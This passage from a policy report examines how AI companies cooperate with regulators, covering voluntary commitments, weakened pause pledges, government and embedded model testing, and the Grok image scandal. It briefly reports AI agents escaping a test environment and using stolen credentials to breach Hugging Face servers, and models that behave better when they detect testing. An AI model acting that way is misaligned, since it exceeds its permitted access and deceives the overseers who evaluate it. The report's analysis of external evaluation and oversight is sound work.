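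Because eSafety did not test the products, it also could not always tell whether an answer was frank or merely flattering to the company. eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their prompts, but Chai said that a separate model then provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The published findings include both statements, and someone would have to try the chatbot to learn which is closer to the truth.

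eSafety's head, Julie Inman Grant, has since asked for the means to do this. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports Inman Grant's argument that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the power to examine platforms and AI systems independently. With that power, eSafety could check a company's candour directly. At present it can catch a blank box much more easily than a false answer.

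### Leaving the market

Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was already in contact with it about protecting children. eSafety still sent the formal notice about two weeks later, because the process was under way and Chub AI might return. Chub AI answered it, which shows that a company can keep cooperating after it has officially left a country. It had no Australian business left to protect, though it may still have feared a fine.

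By the definition used here, Chub AI cooperated with the request for information, but it declined to build the safeguards that eSafety expected of a service open to Australian children. eSafety considers the withdrawal a positive development, and it probably is for those children, though it does nothing for children in other countries. The survey's figure of 0.4% suggests that about 10,000 of Australia's 2.5 million children aged 10 to 17 had used the service.

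Chub AI's withdrawal may not keep out every Australian either, because the company identified Australians by their internet addresses, which a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise. Before it left, the company had blocked explicit companions in Australia. Users who searched for some companions saw a message that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN".

Chai's decision to end free access is a partial withdrawal. A subscription will put off many children, but it is not an age check, so a child with access to a parent's payment card could still subscribe.

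Withdrawal also distorts the enforcement history. Chub AI reported some of the weakest safeguards of the four companies, then left before the new codes applied to it. eSafety has recorded no breach by Chub AI, just as it has recorded none by a company that stayed and fixed its product.

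## How well companies kept their promises to governments

Australia can fine a company that doesn't answer an information notice, but companies have usually faced no penalty for breaking voluntary commitments. Their record on these commitments is therefore a better guide to what they do for governments when nothing forces them to. The evidence is weaker, though, because the promises were vague and governments didn't check whether companies kept them.

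### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy of the model.

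The promises covered fewer models than they appeared to. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the September text only to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. A company that never built such a model had no commitments to carry out.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signers on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what each company had published by 31 December 2024. The indicators follow the wording of the eight commitments. The promise on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

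The researchers then searched each company's own documents, by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored press reports and leaks. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They gave a one if the documents showed that the company had done what it promised, and a zero otherwise. A company that had kept a promise but not written about it therefore got a zero, even though only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

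The two scorers agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Since about half of the final scores were ones, two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, so 75.6% is decent but not strong agreement. Much of the difficulty came from the wording. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

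A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it met. OpenAI met 25 (83.3%) and Apple met four (13.3%). The average score was 53.3%. If Wang and colleagues had averaged the eight commitment scores instead, OpenAI would have scored 85% and Apple 11%, because that method gives more weight to commitments with few indicators. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so Anthropic, at 80%, met only one fewer than OpenAI.

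| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

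The highest average, for labelling, is misleading because the scorers gave full marks to the half of the companies that made no image or audio models. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

The paper is inconsistent about the lowest average score, which was for protecting model weights. Its introduction gives 17% and lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but its score table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Both figures probably understate how well companies protect their weights, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public and some signers hardly develop models at all.

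Sharing non-public information with government is the indicator closest to cooperation with a regulator. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them promote those models.

### What the high scorers had in common

Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, scored 74.4% on average, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September.

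These are almost the same finding, because the first seven signers were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, no better than the typical later signer, and was the only one of the seven that did not reply when MIT Technology Review asked them in 2024 what they had done about their promises. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's record gives no reason to think that signing early matters by itself.

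Forum membership also raised scores directly, since companies got a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. All six members and only three non-members got another point for sharing information with other companies. Without these two indicators, the gap between members and non-members shrinks only from about 34 percentage points to 30, so most of it has some other cause.

Company size is a poor explanation for the differences in scores. Apple and Nvidia are enormous but scored 13% and 50%, while Anthropic, a far smaller company, scored 80%. Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off date, though, while the others had more than 15. Developing models does not guarantee a high score either. Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI all built their own models and scored between 37% and 43%.

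Readiness to publish facts about models doesn't explain why Forum members scored higher than non-members. Among the non-members, Nvidia and IBM scored 86% on the public reporting commitment, the same as Google and Amazon, but only 50% and 53% overall. Cohere matched OpenAI on public reporting but scored 40 points lower overall. Still, the scorers read only public documents, and Forum members may be better at producing the ones they look for. Describing a model is different from describing how a company guards it or handles warnings, and the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

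The most likely explanation is that the commitments suited frontier companies, which already did much of what the White House asked. The study did not measure how the companies behaved before they signed, so it can't show that the promises changed their behavior.

### The scores in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, published a more recent comparison, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.3 as the maximum, and averaged them.

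| Company | Overall score | Grade | Grade for information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

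These grades depend on benchmark results, military work and research on existential risk as well as cooperation, so a company could answer every regulator promptly and truthfully and still fail. The area most closely related to cooperation is information sharing, which includes reporting incidents to governments and signing the EU's Code of Practice. In that area, the reviewers also considered whether a company had taken a political position by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

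The reviewers' own views may matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and run more evaluations. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave it an F for current harms, citing sexualised images made with Grok. The institute had just added indicators on serious incidents and military use to that area, and this change may explain part of xAI's fall.

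The institute's survey resembles an eSafety notice, except that companies have no legal duty to answer it. On 20 April 2026 the institute emailed the companies 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Five replied. xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began. The five that replied have the five highest scores, but this is partly circular, because replying counts towards the grade and gives the reviewers more to credit. The institute is also a campaign group, and a company that ignores it may still answer a regulator.

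Of the four companies in both scorecards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places in each, with Meta behind them. That is some evidence that the order is stable, though both scorecards rely mainly on public documents and so can miss what companies did not publish.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and four more joined later. In its framework, each company was to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds.

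According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 12 of the 20 signers had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six that had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026.

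Even a published framework may not contain what the company promised. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had both. So less than a third of the signers had put both parts of the Seoul promise into their own rules.

### Weaker pledges to pause

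According to the Future of Life Institute, four of those six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. OpenAI's change came first, and METR still counted its framework as having both conditions.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

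Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. Reviewers for the safety index argue that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions slow that race but set no minimum level of safeguards. If the least careful developer lowers its safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own as long as they remain somewhat stronger. OpenAI also judges for itself how much risk its system would add, and once one dangerous system is on the market, it is easy to argue that a second adds little.

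Anthropic made the biggest change. In its original 2023 policy, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge.

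Anthropic's main reason for giving up its pledge is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so the pledge had not yet put it at a disadvantage when it gave the pledge up.

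*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, gives a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The timing fits this account. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one year. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold just before reaching it. Anthropic could cite the same episode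 as proof that the old policy gave it bad incentives, and both could be right.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it is building a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Both conditions require Anthropic to know a lot about its rivals' unreleased work, so these promises will rarely bind it. It also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. In April it added a sentence clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

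Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the old pledge already had an escape clause. By the second version of the policy, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. They think being honest about this is better than retaining a promise the company would not keep.

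The critics' objections are serious, though. A pause would have credibly signaled danger, and Anthropic will not get the same reaction by reporting that a risk is unacceptable and then justifying the release. Other companies may copy Anthropic's retreat without adopting the new reports. The critics also argue that if no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a similar reason, that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Google may now judge its security for a dangerous model adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If a model could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before Google releases the model to outsiders, but not before Google uses it internally or develops it further.

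Google's framework still makes further development conditional on adequate security, although a competitor's low standards can help to satisfy that condition. One of the index's reviewers therefore overstated the change in concluding that Google had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. Other parts of the framework became stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the new version a meaningful improvement because it tracks some risks earlier and requires better protection against insiders. The commentary also criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a release.

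The case against Meta is the weakest. Meta said in its earlier framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The index's reviewers think Meta has weakened this pledge, but its April 2026 framework still has a critical threshold, which covers models that are dangerous even to keep developing. Meta also rose two places in the edition of the index that contains this criticism, which shows how little the overall grade depends on keeping promises.

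Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of them would require well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have very different owners and leaders, yet all three tied their promises to what competitors do. For a promise as expensive as stopping work on a product, competition seems to matter more than who runs the company.

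It is debatable whether the weaker pledges break the Seoul commitments. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, and they made no exception for when competitors are careless. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry unless other companies do too, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. However, the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company that nears one can raise it and still claim to have kept its word.

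## Which companies let government testers examine their models

A company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities means more if outsiders can run the tests. The terms on which it gives government testers and private evaluators access are a good guide to what it will reveal voluntarily.

### Agreements with the government institutes

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in August 2024. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, announced the terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and it planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST did not say how long the access would last or who could publish the results, and it did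 not mention internal company data or models with their safeguards removed.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes. Outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. But OpenAI's answer covered government and private testers together, so it is unclear whether the two institutes saw the early versions.

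Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. These also cover testing before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, though the word "may" seems to leave that choice to them. Access to such models matters because testers learn little about how well a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one.

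MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The terms announced in 2024 may therefore no longer describe what the two companies provide.

Meta was not among these five companies, but it does give some outsiders access to its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. xAI did not take part in the pilot, although it signed with CAISI two months later. Judged only by these two requests, Meta would look more open than xAI to a private evaluator and less open to the government.

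No Chinese developer was among the five either. Government testers can still, without any agreement, download models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers that publish their weights, and try to remove the safeguards. But they get the model only when everyone else does, and learn nothing about how the company trained it or what the company uses internally.

### What a test before release can miss

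Even a full test of a finished model misses a lot. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, in search of information they needed for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

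Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The risk then depends partly on how well the company monitors its own systems, which a tester can't learn from the model alone. Some models also detect when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result.

Private evaluators had obtained some deeper access by 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read chains of thought. But testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, including work the testers produced with them. A tester who found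 a serious flaw in a model that OpenAI never released would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

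OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can request delays to publication. Two assessors published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

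| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased; selected evaluations and transcripts |
| **Limits on publication** | Narrow redactions | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what its employees said, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

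METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Goodfire will analyse how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce confirms this, saying its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. The Accord evidently requires less than Altman promised.

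Some of OpenAI's terms protect the evaluators. Transluce can publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to redact a finding only because it is unfavourable. But Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which are the models Apollo's argument is about.

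Money may also influence testers. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

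The blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that even METR can act as a check, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its published reviews are more critical of Anthropic than a captured evaluator's would probably be, but this doesn't resolve the objection about authority. METR needs Anthropic's continued consent, unlike a bank supervisor, which can stay even if the bank wants it to leave.

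### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had already shown some independence in May 2026, when it published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI might automate research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small to show much, and had counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

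METR could also draw on non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a public report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

In the public version of its next risk report, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but an overall speed-up above two still seemed plausible to the company. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than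 two".

The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at compressing two years of AI progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

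Anthropic gave METR a lot of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR expected. METR did not ask for or receive unreleased models to try out.

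Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

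That reason is hard to dismiss, because helping competitors speed up could be dangerous. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the details were commercially sensitive and that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but thinks Congress should demand the full version.

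Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR researchers had seen only its internal risk report, so there was much less secret information to remove. Counting redactions would therefore make the more open arrangement look like the more secretive one.

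### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three published an open letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

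*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

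OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which policies they broke, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that invites evaluators in can still have good reason to punish an employee who gives them something outside the agreed scope. The researchers worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, which is plausible even if OpenAI's account is true, because employees who aren't sure what they can share will probably tell METR less than the rules allow.

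OpenAI signed the agreements with METR and three other assessors about six weeks after the dismissals became public, so it was clearly still willing to let evaluators in. However, Apollo can rely on employees' statements in print only after OpenAI confirms them, which gives the company considerable control over what staff can contribute. Apollo can report when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement.

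### Requests that have nothing to do with testing

Anthropic has opened itself to evaluators more than OpenAI has, but in 2026 it refused a demand from the Pentagon. The Next Web reported in October that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

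The courts have split over this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

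Anthropic was uncooperative here if cooperation means meeting a public authority's requests. By that definition, a company could have improved its record by dropping two safeguards for the Pentagon. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted fewer limits on a product, while safety regulators usually want more. The appeals court's reasoning also conflicts with what safety regulators need, because they rely on developers being able to change or restrict a model after finding a danger in it.

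The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026. Obeying a binding order is weaker evidence of willingness to cooperate than inviting testers in, since the company has much less choice. CAISI, whose testers examine unreleased models that developers give them, is part of the same department, so the order could make developers more cautious about what they volunteer.

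Companies therefore seem to cooperate in some cases and not in others, rather than being more or less cooperative overall. Anthropic opened its internal records to METR but refused the Pentagon. xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models, while X, which has the same owner, spent years in court over an Australian questionnaire. Meta let METR examine its internal models but is not one of CAISI's five partners.

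This is consistent with Gray and Deily's finding that a steel plant was more likely to comply if its owner's other plants did. Those plants all faced the same kind of air pollution rules. A company's past conduct may predict its response to a similar request quite well, but be a poor guide to how it will respond when another authority asks for something different.

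## The Grok image scandal and the regulators' demands on X

In late 2025 users of X discovered that Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the platform, would undress people in photographs if asked, and some used it on pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats that estimate as a minimum and describes all the images as child sexual abuse material. Ofcom said only that such images may amount to it.

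Regulators wanted X and xAI to stop Grok from producing the images and to explain how it had happened. X partly fixed the product within weeks. Finding out what had gone wrong took much longer, and neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a decision by early December 2026.

### The first two weeks of January

Ofcom contacted X in early January 2026 and demanded an explanation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. In its first public statement, reported in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. In it, X blamed users and did not promise to change Grok.

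xAI sent Ofcom a response on 9 January, and Ofcom then asked it for urgent clarification of how it was protecting British users. Ofcom was also dissatisfied with X's initial response, and on 12 January it opened a formal investigation into the platform. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the public would not accept any delay, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend before Ofcom opened its investigation. Both restored access within weeks after X promised safeguards.

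By 15 January X had said that it now prevented users from editing pictures of people into explicit images. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* attributes this to mounting pressure, including a new inquiry in California. Ofcom called the change a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. Too much happened in those few days to credit the change to any single regulator. The blocks in Asia may have mattered as much as anything Ofcom did, since a company loses much less by restricting one feature than by being blocked in a whole country.

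The new limits did not fully work. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still generated sexualised images of people, even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

Internal documents cited by Vergnolle suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A team that small might be able to restrict a feature quickly, but it would struggle to answer detailed questions from several regulators at once.

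### What X changed and what it handed over

The table separates changes to X's service from the information X gave regulators.

| Case | What X changed | What X handed over | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom: Grok images | Limited image editing; fixed its age gates | A first reply that did not satisfy Ofcom | Open, no findings |
| Ofcom: hate and terror content | Reviewed user reports faster | First quarterly performance report | Ofcom still doubts how well X removes illegal content |
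| European Commission: breaches that led to the December 2025 fine | Promised remedies | A plan of action | Plan approved in July 2026 |
| European Commission: Grok images | Limited image editing | Three annual risk reports that did not assess Grok | Undecided |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says that the regulator used its formal powers to gather "an extensive amount of information". X presumably supplied much of it, and Ofcom has not publicly complained about X's answers in this case.

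While examining this evidence, Ofcom also found that users who had not verified their age could, in certain circumstances, still open pornographic material that X had placed behind an age gate. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, in response to the fix, Ofcom set aside the part of its investigation about protecting children from harmful content. It made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to protect children, so the possible breach stayed out of X's enforcement history.

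Ofcom is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. If it has reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. Ofcom can fine a platform and, in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from it or internet providers to block it.

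Ofcom's powers over xAI are less clear. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornographic material, so many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside it. Ofcom opened its investigation into X, where people shared the images, and said only that it was assessing whether to investigate xAI as well.

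A private lawsuit may establish more about xAI's responsibility. On 3 June the Labour MP Jess Asato sued the company in the High Court over sexualised images that users had made of her with Grok. She relies on privacy and data protection law, and she argues that xAI is liable even though users wrote the prompts (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). English courts have not yet settled that question.

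### Faster review of hate and terror content

Ofcom also obtained promises from X without a formal finding or a fine. In December 2025 it began checking how the largest social media companies handled reports of illegal hate and terror content. On 15 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted public commitments from X. The company promised to review such reports from British users within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, measured over three months. It also agreed to block British access to reported accounts if it determined that banned terrorist organisations ran them, to consult experts about its reporting systems, and to send Ofcom quarterly performance data for a year.

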